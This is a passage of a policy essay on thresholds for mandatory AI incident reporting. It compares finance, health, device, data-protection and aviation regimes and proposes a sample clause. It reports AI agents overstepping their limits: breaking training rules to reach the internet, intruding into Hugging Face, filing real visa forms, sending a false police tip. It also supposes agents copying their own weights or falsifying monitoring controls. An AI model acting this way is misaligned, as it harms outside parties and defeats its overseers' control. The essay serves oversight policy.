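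The US federal government is testing how much companies will do without a legal duty, and its approach became more voluntary during 2026. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, an early draft of the order gave the government 90 days for a mandatory review of new models. After the industry objected, the signed version made the review voluntary, shortened it to 30 days and softened the reporting requirements.

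In early August, the White House presented large AI companies with a voluntary framework for such reviews. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government did not publish the framework and that smaller labs were unhappy. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies had sent back changes to a draft, and that the final text had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models cause before they are released. OpenAI had revealed its role in such an incident two weeks earlier. One Axios source said that the government was relying on companies to know when they were making a new frontier model.

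Leaving a framework unpublished makes the race to the bottom worse. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its promises, and even its rivals have to rely on what they remember from the meeting where the framework was discussed.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a public accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as part of a self-regulatory approach. The companies promised to introduce strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the results. None of these promises covers reporting incidents to the government.

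Meta refused to sign the Code, which helps companies show that they comply with a law, but it signed the accord, which has no legal force. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord with the fines that the same companies face in the EU. Because a weaker agreement can attract a company that rejected a stronger one, the number of signatures is a poor measure of what a voluntary agreement achieves.

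Rugaber and colleagues also note that companies were already taking, or had promised to take, some of the steps in the accord. If the common standard only describes what every signatory already does, it prevents some backsliding but doesn't improve anything. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told them that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers could reduce the risks.

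The accord has since become more specific. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays a report that officials and company leaders agreed on 3 December to set deadlines for its four main goals. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

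An auditor with access to a company's logs could greatly raise the chance that someone discovers a hidden incident. In the two-company example, though, detection matters only if the company loses something when it is caught. If the auditor reports only to the company's own board, the company faces no fine and may lose no customers. The accord leaves open turning its steps into law, and a good first law would require auditors to tell the government about unreported incidents.

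The January standards will be a clearer test than the appointment of auditors. If every signatory already meets them when they appear, the companies have probably agreed on the lowest standard that any of them already followed. If at least one company changes its practice to meet them, the accord will have achieved something that is unlikely under the race argument.

### The proposed safety pact

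On 4 September, three state lawmakers who wrote their states' frontier AI laws had asked the companies for a more ambitious agreement. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, which the companies would negotiate together and third parties would verify. They said the framework should not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

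The pact would directly address one cause of the race, companies' fear that their rivals are cutting corners. If that fear is the main reason they cut corners themselves, independent checks could reassure them and work without fines. This is the version of the example in which each company keeps reporting as long as it can see that the other does.

If a company does better by staying silent whatever its rival does, as in the original payoffs, verification won't be enough. The companies would also have to agree on a penalty, such as a large deposit that a company loses if the verifier finds an incident it hid. Companies could still leave the agreement, and a developer that never joined would lose nothing. Joint decisions to slow down could also raise questions under competition law, since rivals would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

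An agreement on reporting alone would be easier to reach than one on the pace of AI development. Each company could give the same independent verifier access to its incident log, and the verifier could publish how many incidents each company had recorded and how many that company had reported to an authority. Companies would not have to delay models or reveal trade secrets, and each could see whether it was the only one reporting.

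## What reporting rules in other industries show

Banks, airlines, device makers and governments already report failures under rules that settle some questions AI law has left open, such as how many people an incident must affect and when a company counts as knowing about it. Each of the five regimes below illustrates one design choice.

| Regime | Design choice | What has to be reported | Deadline |
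|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial rules (DORA) | Several measurable thresholds | IT failures that pass enough of the thresholds, and some intrusions | Usually within 24 hours of awareness |
| WHO health regulations | A list of diseases that always count | Any case of four diseases, and other events that meet two of four criteria | 24 hours after assessment |
| US medical devices | A definition of awareness | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Usually 30 days after awareness |
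| EU data protection | A low threshold | Data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after awareness |
| US aviation | Mandatory accident reports plus protected near-miss reports | Accidents and some serious incidents | Immediately |

### Measurable thresholds in finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to EU banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. They must report "major" IT incidents, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines largely in numbers. An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of these conditions:

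- it affects more than 10% of the clients who use a service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of daily transactions
- it lasts more than 24 hours, or stops a critical service for more than two hours
- it has an impact in at least two EU countries
- it costs the firm more than €100,000
- it affects the firm's reputation, for which one media report can be enough
- it compromises data in a way that harms the firm's business or its compliance with regulation

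Suppose a small bank's app has 5,000 users and 800 of them can't make payments for three hours. The bank must report the incident because 16% of its clients lost a critical service for more than two hours. A bank with 10 million users would reach the client threshold when just over 100,000 of them, or 1%, were affected. A firm that doesn't know how many clients an incident affected must estimate the number.

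If someone gains malicious, unauthorised access to a firm's systems and data loss may follow, the incident is major even if nobody has confirmed any damage. Such a break-in doesn't need to meet two conditions. The European Commission explains that the effects of an intrusion may not be known immediately. This rule would suit the Hugging Face intrusion better than California's injury requirement does, although lawyers could dispute whether an AI agent that nobody told to attack is "malicious".

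DORA also requires firms to report small incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. For example, a fault might lock 60,000 clients out of a large bank's app for 90 minutes in March and a different 50,000 for 90 minutes in June. Neither outage passes the limits for clients or downtime, but together they pass both. Most firms must check for such patterns every month. The AI rules have no comparable way to add up harm across incidents.

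The firm must submit its first report within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If an incident becomes major only later, for example by lasting more than 24 hours, the firm has four hours from the classification.

### What the first year of DORA reports showed

Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). These authorities are the three EU agencies that oversee banking, insurance and financial markets. Almost 60% of the incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none. The authorities suggest that this is because firms were good at containing problems. Another explanation may be that the reporting thresholds catch many minor incidents, and the figures aren't enough to tell which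 explanation is right.

The total leaves out about 15% of the incidents firms had notified, because no final report had arrived by the February 2026 cut-off. It also counts some events many times, since every affected firm files its own report. The failure of a central payment system in February 2025 and the power cut in Spain and Portugal that April both produced peaks.

Firms reported inconsistently even with numerical thresholds. One company applied the criteria differently for much of the year, which inflated its sector's total. Almost 40% of reports gave the cost as zero, although firms are supposed to count staff time spent on an incident. Some firms entered dates in a field meant for amounts of money.

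Banks and other credit institutions reported 0.57 incidents per firm, about three times the average. They had been reporting under an earlier payments law since 2018, so they may have been more used to it. The European Supervisory Authorities also point out that banks run heavily used digital services and often share systems within a group. AI developers have no such history of reporting, so low numbers in the first few years would be weak evidence that their models are safe.

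In their final reports, firms described quick technical repairs followed by longer-term changes, such as better monitoring and testing. They might have made these changes anyway. The authorities plan to help national regulators follow up on overdue cases in 2026.

### Diseases that countries must always report

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations make governments responsible for reporting. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text, which took effect for most countries in September 2025. A government must notify WHO of any case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS, even without evidence that the disease is spreading or that anyone has died.

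For other events, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. Governments must always apply the questions to some diseases, including cholera and Ebola, and to any event of potential international concern whose cause is unknown. Including unknown causes matters because a list can contain only dangers that someone has already recognised. Governments should be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours, and then have 24 hours to notify WHO.

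In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues tested the four questions on 175 past disease events. An investigator answered them using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who didn't know the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern.

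The questions caught 44 of the 46 events that the experts considered important, but they also flagged 80 of the 129 others. Nearly two out of three reports would therefore have been false alarms. The early answers to some questions were much more reliable than others:

| Question | Early answer matched the experts' view |
|---|---|
| Serious impact | 49.7% |
| Unusual or unexpected | 58.3% |
| International spread | 81.1% |
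| Travel or trade restrictions | 96% |

The investigator's view of whether an event would be serious was about as reliable as a coin toss. Laws that require companies to judge future risk could have the same problem. California's law, for example, includes a test of whether a model's deception has "materially increased" the chance of catastrophe. The problem applies less to the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which mostly covers harm that has already happened. The result also has limits, because the experts' judgments were themselves opinions and real officials would probably discard some obviously minor events before asking the questions.

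Edelstein and colleagues consider the false alarms acceptable while there are few reports, because missing a dangerous outbreak would be much worse. WHO's secure website listed only 24 events reported by the United States between 2007 and the end of 2011, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*.

A list is easier to put into practice than a set of questions. A 2009 survey of US states and other jurisdictions, *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations*, found that more than 90% required reports of suspected cases of the four diseases within 24 hours, but only 25% used WHO's questions to assess risks. These figures don't show how many cases doctors reported.

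### When a government stays silent

In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 13% of the officials responsible for contacting WHO said they had never submitted a notification, possibly because their countries had nothing to report. 5% said they had at some point decided not to notify WHO of a possible emergency, and one reason given was "maybe fear of its impact".

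WHO can follow up reports from other sources without waiting for a government to notify it. It can ask the government to verify these reports, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries.

Outside sources can publish reports sooner than official bodies. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared 322 outbreak reports from 2003 to 2009 and found that ProMED-mail, an independent disease-alert service, published them about four days before WHO on average. WHO may have known about some of these outbreaks before it published reports on them, so the gap probably exaggerates how late it found out.

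Verification depends on governments replying, and in 2024 WHO reported continuing delays. At the 2026 World Health Assembly, the health network Medicus Mundi International asked for more information on requests that governments hadn't answered within 24 hours. An AI regulator with a similar power could still have helped in the earlier example of the hospital whose records an agent deleted. It could have read the newspaper article and asked every large provider to check whether its model was involved.

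### When a device maker counts as aware

US rules for medical devices define when a company becomes aware of an incident much more precisely than the AI rules do. Under Part 803 of the Food and Drug Administration's regulations, a manufacturer generally becomes aware when any employee acquires information, from any source, that reasonably suggests a reportable event has happened. A sales representative who hears about a death at a hospital can therefore start the reporting period, even if nobody in the legal department knows.

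The manufacturer then has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, which covers many near misses. The deadline shortens to five working days if the manufacturer needs to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

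The report must contain everything "reasonably known" to the manufacturer, which the regulations define as:

- information it already has
- information it can get by contacting the hospital or whoever first reported the event
- information it can get by testing or analysing the device

A manufacturer that leaves information out of a report must explain why and describe how it tried to get it. A signatory to the EU's Code of Practice must also record what is missing, but it can report "to the best of [its] knowledge", and the Code has no comparable list of what it should have found.

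These rules strictly define what a company must find out after a warning, but they do less to ensure that it receives one. They would therefore only partly solve the problem of Provider B, the invented company that kept no logs of what its model did at the hospital. B's deadline would still begin only when an employee received information pointing to its model, and the newspaper article wouldn't have counted because it blamed a faulty update. But once the journalist had contacted B, it would have to question the hospital, examine its model and explain why it couldn't supply the commands.

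Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers' mandatory reports make up 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database. The agency would therefore receive little if it relied on volunteers, but the estimate doesn't measure how many events manufacturers miss or hide.

Vaguer rules have worked badly elsewhere. When the US road-safety agency did not make clear which documents about safety defects it wanted, carmakers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers. One carmaker later recalled its cars over the same problems. Wei and Heim also warn that companies may keep fewer records if they expect reports to be used against them in court. A strict definition of what a company knows could further discourage record-keeping unless the company also has a duty to investigate.

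### A low threshold for data breaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes reporting the default. Article 33 requires an organisation to notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. It must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, and give reasons if it is late.

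An employer will probably have to report a breach if an employee sends a payroll file to the wrong customer, but probably not if the employee loses a laptop whose contents are securely encrypted and backed up. The employer must record both breaches, so that the regulator can later check its decision not to report the lost laptop. The AI rules give regulators much less to check when a company decides that an event isn't reportable.

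In November 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting notifications to breaches likely to create a *high* risk and extending the deadline to 96 hours. This suggests it thought the low threshold was giving authorities too many reports of little value.

The best evidence Wei and Heim cite on the effects of breach reporting comes from the United States, where state laws vary enough for researchers to compare them. One study found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. The threat of having to report may have made companies more careful. This result is particularly useful because few studies of reporting systems measure harm to the public rather than the number of reports. But US breach laws differ from the EU's, so the same effect may not occur in Europe.

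The same research shows that where states exempted breaches of encrypted data from reporting, companies also did not report breaches in which thieves had taken the decryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

Overlapping duties can also make reporting harder. The US government has at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, and some of these requirements duplicate each other. In the EU, an attack that exposes a bank's customer data can require reports under both DORA and data protection law.

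### Accidents and near misses in aviation

American aviation handles accidents and near misses separately. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which cannot regulate or fine anyone, investigates accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can voluntarily report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the voluntary system and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator can't use these reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who almost lands on an occupied runway therefore has a good reason to report it, but reporting a crash doesn't prevent an investigation. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules also require no-blame investigations of near misses.

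The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim conclude that it regularly identifies hazards and provides information unavailable elsewhere. It is less useful for measuring how common a problem is, because a rise in reports could mean more near misses or more pilots willing to admit to them.

Near misses make up most of the available evidence in some fields. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. If the hospital had collected only reports of major harm, it would have missed more than 99% of these incidents.

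Researchers can sometimes estimate what share of incidents gets reported. A study cited in the longer version of Wei and Heim estimated that airlines and others reported about 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of reports. A high rate is easier to achieve for collisions, which often leave dents or dead birds, than for near misses that only the pilots noticed.

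The US railways copied this approach with much less success, even though NASA also runs their system. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought the system was ineffective. Protection from punishment is not enough to make companies join. The aviation regulator involved the industry early when it designed its system, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions.

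### Which designs suit which aims

Wei and Heim published their study of these and other systems in November 2025. They used an initial set of articles to identify nine American industries where safety is critical and incident reporting is well established: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They drew on research about these industries and AI to define seven features of a reporting system, such as who reports and what happens afterwards. They then chose specific systems, classified them by these features and looked for common or successful practices.

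Their main finding is that learning from incidents and holding companies responsible usually call for different designs.

| Feature | Suits learning | Suits accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Often voluntary | Usually mandatory |
| Recipient | An agency that can't punish | A regulator |
| Events | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mostly severe harm |
| Reporter's identity | Often hidden, especially for employees | Usually known to the regulator if a company reports |
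| What follows | Analysis and shared warnings | Audits, corrections or fines |

The division isn't strict. A regulator can learn from mandatory reports, and members of the public may need anonymity when they accuse a company.

The study covers industries with well-established reporting, where reporting is most likely to have worked. It therefore can't show how often such systems fail, though it does discuss the failure in rail. All the cases are American, and Wei and Heim didn't compare the benefits of reporting with its costs. They also leave open whether an AI threshold should be a list of events, a measure of harm or a description of a model's behaviour.

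### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A model's part in a harm can be much harder to detect than the incidents other industries report. A plane crash leaves wreckage, and investigators know which aircraft it was. Laboratories can test for smallpox, and a bank notices when its payments stop. But if a man stops taking his heart medicine after asking a chatbot about side effects and dies a month later, his family may not know about the conversation, and no medical test will reveal it.

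Even if the family complains, the model's provider may not hear about it. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Suppose a pharmacy bought the chatbot from a software company that uses another company's model. If the pharmacy and the software company each pass on half the complaints they receive, a quarter of those made to the pharmacy reach the model's provider.

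This also makes it harder to combine small incidents. If a model gave dangerous medical advice once in every 100,000 answers, and 300 apps each used it to give 100,000 answers a week, there would be about 300 bad answers a week, but each app company would see only about one. DORA's rule on recurring incidents wouldn't help, because each firm adds up only its own incidents.

The financial sector has begun to deal with this problem, since other companies' failures caused 29% of its major incidents in 2025. DORA requires firms to record their IT contracts in a register, which supervisors can use to trace incidents to a common supplier. Under certain conditions, the supplier can also file one combined report for all affected firms. None of the AI reporting duties described so far includes a register of which products run on which models.

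The WHO list raises a different difficulty, because health officials can see both a dangerous disease and the people who have it, whereas a provider might see its model help someone with a biological weapon without learning what that person did next. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting before harm is confirmed is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. By that reasoning, a list would be more useful for AI, but the list would have to consist of things a provider can observe, such as the theft of model weights, instead of the harm itself.

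Aviation's protection for people who report would also be harder to provide in AI. Removing a pilot's name works because there are many thousands of pilots. By one count, California's law covers only five companies, so a detailed report about a frontier model would often reveal its developer even without a name. AI employees have almost no unions to negotiate protections for them, and Wei and Heim suggest that competition makes AI companies less willing than airlines to share information.

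AI incidents are easier to investigate than plane crashes in one respect. A provider that has kept the model can run it again on the same inputs hundreds of times, change one instruction and see whether the dangerous answer disappears. This is possible only if the provider or the company whose product used the model saved those inputs.

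## What a credible threshold would contain

Saved inputs help only if someone outside the company knows there is something to investigate, and that depends on the reporting threshold. A good threshold should pass five tests:

1. The provider can tell whether the triggering event has happened, using records that it keeps or could reasonably keep.
2. The authority learns something it would not have learned anyway.
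3. An outsider can check whether the provider has complied.
4. The authority can deal with the number of reports it receives.
5. A provider that reports honestly ends up no worse off than one that hides the same event.

Existing thresholds fail some of these tests. SB 53's deception category requires a developer to judge a model's purpose and a change in catastrophic risk, neither of which appears in logs. A disaster that kills 50 people is easy to recognise, but the state will already know about it before the developer reports it.

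Compliance is especially hard to check. The public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, hacked companies, government evaluators and AI companies' own announcements, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the think tank GovAI. None of these sources shows how many events a company kept to itself. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, so that inspectors have records to examine. It also recommends more reliable attribution of agents' actions, which would help a company that agents have broken into, as happened to Hugging Face, find out whose agents they were.

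The tests also conflict. With a broader trigger, the authority learns more but has more to read. A larger fine for hiding incidents encourages companies to report but also makes their lawyers more cautious about what the reports contain.

### Broader triggers with lighter reports

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on the information most likely to change what the government or the public believes about risk. They suggest three kinds: anything unexpected, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody had been harmed. Because "loss of control" and "deception" are so hard to prove, either would be enough to require a report, but a report could also be required without them.

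This wide trigger would come with a light reporting duty. A company would send a simple notice if a full report would interfere with containing the problem, and many less urgent events could wait for a periodic report. Today's narrow categories would still apply to more demanding disclosures. An agency would be able to change the list of events, since a type of failure that is surprising in 2026 may be routine and well understood by 2028.

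The principle is sound, but it would make a poor trigger by itself. A developer that claimed to have expected everything would have nothing unexpected to report. SB 53 has much the same problem, because it sets no baseline for "materially increased" risk. The principle works better as a guide for legislators or officials choosing which specific events must be reported.

### A short list of events before harm

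Weight exfiltration is the easiest event to put on such a list, because a company can check whether someone has copied its files without knowing who did it or why. Loss of control is harder to define, but the US agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) have jointly published wording that helps. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.)

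Under the agencies' definition, a control incident happens when an agent does something significant without being told to, and this undermines the means of human oversight or the limits its operator has set on the task. The action doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company, or involve deception or hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery. A control near-miss is an event that created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident.

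An episode at Anthropic shows the kind of event this definition would add. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Nobody was hurt and the model apparently deceived no one at Anthropic, so SB 53 would not have required a report, though Anthropic told the government anyway. The event does fit the federal definition well.

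The definition still leaves companies to judge which actions are "significant", and the agencies have left severity scores for future work. It also excludes anything an agent does because an attacker directed it to. That exclusion is reasonable for studying how agents misbehave, but a reporting law would need a separate item for theft of model weights by human hackers.

GovAI would go further and make near misses reportable by law. It would explicitly include events during training, evaluation and internal use, and require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would also have to plan how to fix the failure, and someone would check that they did.

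### OpenAI's amendments

The changes OpenAI requested in August 2026 are narrower. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

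The word "could" improves on the present law because it allows a report before anyone has confirmed damage. The monitoring duty would also fill a serious gap, since SB 53 doesn't generally require developers to look for incidents. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify.

OpenAI's definition would leave out many other incidents. It would not cover the visa applications or another of Anthropic's incidents, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, because neither bypassed security or exposed secrets. It also leaves out an agent that breaks into its own developer's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July, unless the agent also exposes another organisation's information. The wording closely fits the incident that had just embarrassed OpenAI and would be less useful for later ones.

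### California's order and recommendations

In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom asked two state agencies for advice on changing the AI safety laws, including the definition of a critical safety incident. The new definition would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. He also asked about placing independent verifiers inside AI companies and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. The agencies had until 16 November to reply, and their recommendations could be the basis for a special legislative session, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

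The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's summary, they would expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's development. Companies would need verified ways to shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

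All this requires legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators will then have to turn "a range of loss-of-control incidents" into a definition that a company's engineers can apply.

The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, published eight days before the recommendations, treats SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own methods for managing risk and the government checks their claims. The report calls for sufficient information on serious incidents. It also identifies triage, or how officials sort the information they receive, as one of the early choices that will affect the law for years.

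### What governments have adopted

None of these proposals has changed what a company must legally report.

| Proposal, all from 2026 | What companies would report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena, July | Model theft, loss of control and other informative failures, even without harm | Not adopted |
| OpenAI, August | Conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its secrets | Not adopted |
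| Executive Order N-9-26, September | A range of loss-of-control incidents | Signed, but it only requested advice |
| GovAI, September | Near misses, and incidents during training, testing and internal use | Not adopted |
| Federal key practices, October | Control incidents and near misses | Published, but voluntary |
| Carnegie report, November | Sufficient information on serious incidents | Advice |
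| California's recommendations, November | More kinds of safety incident | Awaiting legislation |

The federal government may act before California does. In October, a White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process, Hoefer reported. This demand is not a statute, so a company that ignored it might face political trouble rather than a fine.

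### Three thresholds and five cases

The proposals fall between two extremes. At one end is a threshold of confirmed mass harm, under which a company reports only after a model has helped to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. At the other, a company reports any unexpected safety failure. Between them is a pre-harm list, which here has three items:

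- someone copies or alters a model's weights without permission
- an agent, without instruction, acts on another organisation's systems
- a model disables, bypasses or falsifies a control that its developer uses to contain or monitor it

The table applies each threshold to five cases. In the death case, a man dies after he stops taking his heart medicine on a chatbot's advice, and his family tells the provider. In the near miss, an agent tries to copy its own weights to an outside server, but a network filter stops it.

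| Case | Confirmed mass harm | Pre-harm list | Any unexpected safety failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face intrusion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weight theft with no known damage | No | Yes | Yes |
| One death after chatbot use | No | No | Yes, unless the provider expected such advice |
| Mass deepfakes | No | No | Unclear, since the model did what users asked |
| A contained near miss | No | No | Yes, unless the provider expected the attempt |

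The threshold of confirmed mass harm misses all five cases. It is easy to apply and will never produce too many reports, but the authority learns almost nothing new from it.

The pre-harm list covers both security cases, and an engineer could usually decide whether an event is on it. It does not cover the death, because the chatbot stayed within its limits but gave bad advice. This is a good reason to combine a pre-harm list with a list of serious harms like the EU's. The deepfakes are better reported as a rate, as in tolerance-based monitoring, because no single image shows the scale of the problem.

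Requiring companies to report every unexpected failure would catch the most incidents, but each company's duties would depend on what it had predicted. A developer whose safety documents predicted that agents would try to copy themselves could treat the near miss as expected, while a less thoughtful developer would have to report it. An outsider would also struggle to prove what a company had expected.

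### How many serious events would the agency catch?

A broad threshold can also lead an agency to deal with fewer serious events. Suppose officials would want to act on 100 events a year, and the agency's four analysts have 6,000 working hours a year between them. If a report takes three hours on average, including a call to the company, they can handle 2,000 reports a year.

Under the pre-harm list, five companies would send 400 reports if each had about as many losses of control as the 80 that California alleges at OpenAI. The other figures are guesses.

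| Threshold | Reports received | Serious events among them | Reports handled | Serious events handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed mass harm | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pre-harm list | 400 | 70 | 400 | 70 |
| Any unexpected safety failure | 20,000 | 95 | 2,000 | About 10 |

If companies had to report everything unexpected, the analysts could handle only a tenth of the reports. If the analysts chose those reports at random, they would deal with about a tenth of the 95 serious events. The agency would have far more information than under the pre-harm list but would use it much less effectively.

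Officials would not choose at random. Suppose the form includes a severity rating that makes them five times as likely to pick a serious report as a minor one. They would then handle about 47 serious events, much better but still fewer than 70. To match the list, they would have to be between seven and eight times as likely.

The list's advantage depends on how well legislators choose its items. If it caught only 40 serious events, the broad threshold with the severity rating would do better. An agency could also get some of the benefits of both by adding a monthly summary of lesser events from each of the five companies. At 20 hours each, 60 summaries would take 1,200 hours. The 400 individual reports would take another 1,200 hours, leaving the analysts more than half their time. If the summaries revealed 15 of the serious events that the list missed, the total would rise to 85.

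### A sample clause

The following clause uses this combination. It is written for a law like SB 53, so it applies to frontier developers.

A credible threshold would require a developer to report when it has reasonable grounds to suspect any of four events during the training, testing, internal use or public use of a frontier model: (a) someone has copied or altered the model's weights without permission; (b) an agent running on the model has, without instruction, either entered another organisation's systems without permission or acted on them from inside a test or training run; (c) the model has disabled, bypassed or falsified a control that the developer uses to contain or monitor it; or (d) the model has contributed to a death, or to an injury that needed hospital treatment. Paragraph (c) would not cover behaviour that the developer designed a test to elicit, if all its effects stayed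 inside the test. The developer would be treated as knowing of an event once any employee, contractor or automated monitor received information that would lead a reasonable developer to suspect it or, if the developer had not kept or checked its records with reasonable care, from the time when careful checks would have revealed it. Within 72 hours of knowing, the developer would have to send a notice that identifies the model, what it suspects, when the event happened, who may be affected and whether any danger continues. The notice would not be an admission that the event met the threshold or that the developer broke any law. Within 30 days of knowing, the developer would have to send a full report on the sequence of events, the cause, the safeguards that failed, similar earlier events and the conditions for resuming the activity. Each month, it would also have to summarise any attempts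 at (a), (b) or (c) that its controls stopped. It would have to log its agents' commands and network connections, wherever it runs them, and keep the logs for at least one year. If a report lacked a required fact, the developer would have to explain what is missing, why, how it tried to find out and when it expects to know, and the lack of a required log would not be a valid explanation.

The clause borrows from rules described earlier. The EU's Code of Practice covers suspected involvement in harm, the American rules on medical devices count what any employee learns as the company's knowledge, and New York has a 72-hour reporting deadline.

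An engineer can apply most of section 1 without studying a model's motives. Paragraph (c), for example, covers falsifying a log, whether the agent did it to deceive its developer or only to get a better test score. It doesn't cover ordinary cheating, such as submitting a screenshot of a fake app, because the developer doesn't use the app to contain or monitor the model.

The clause would have mattered most before the Hugging Face intrusion. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents had broken the rules by accessing the internet during training. This looks like a bypassed control under paragraph (c), so OpenAI would have had to file a notice by early June, about five weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. An official could then have asked what OpenAI was doing about the problem, though the notice might not have prevented the attack.

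For the intrusion itself, the clause would have required a notice by 22 July and a full report by 18 August, counting from the security alert of 19 July. OpenAI announced the intrusion publicly on 21 July and published its main report on 26 August. The clause would therefore have changed the timing very little, but it would have required disclosures that OpenAI made by choice.

The rule on constructive knowledge would make more difference to the false police tip. Anthropic's model sent it in July and Anthropic detected it in late September. The police, who learned of it in early October, criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Most of that delay doesn't count under a rule based only on actual awareness, but under section 2 a regulator could ask whether a reasonable check of outgoing messages would have found the tip in July.

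This means a company can miss a deadline before anyone there knows the deadline exists, but only if the company has been careless with its records. A court could impose a smaller fine on a company that reported promptly once it found out.

The clause leaves out hackers who use a model to attack someone, because an item that covered every such attempt could bring in thousands of reports. It also covers only frontier developers. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it copies itself between machines. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) uses this example to argue for independent reporting that covers open models and agents. If someone runs such a worm on private computers, the model's developer has no log to check, so the report has to come from a victim or a researcher.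 Cal OES already accepts confidential reports from the public, so California would mainly need to require officials to read them.

### Would the agency receive too many reports?

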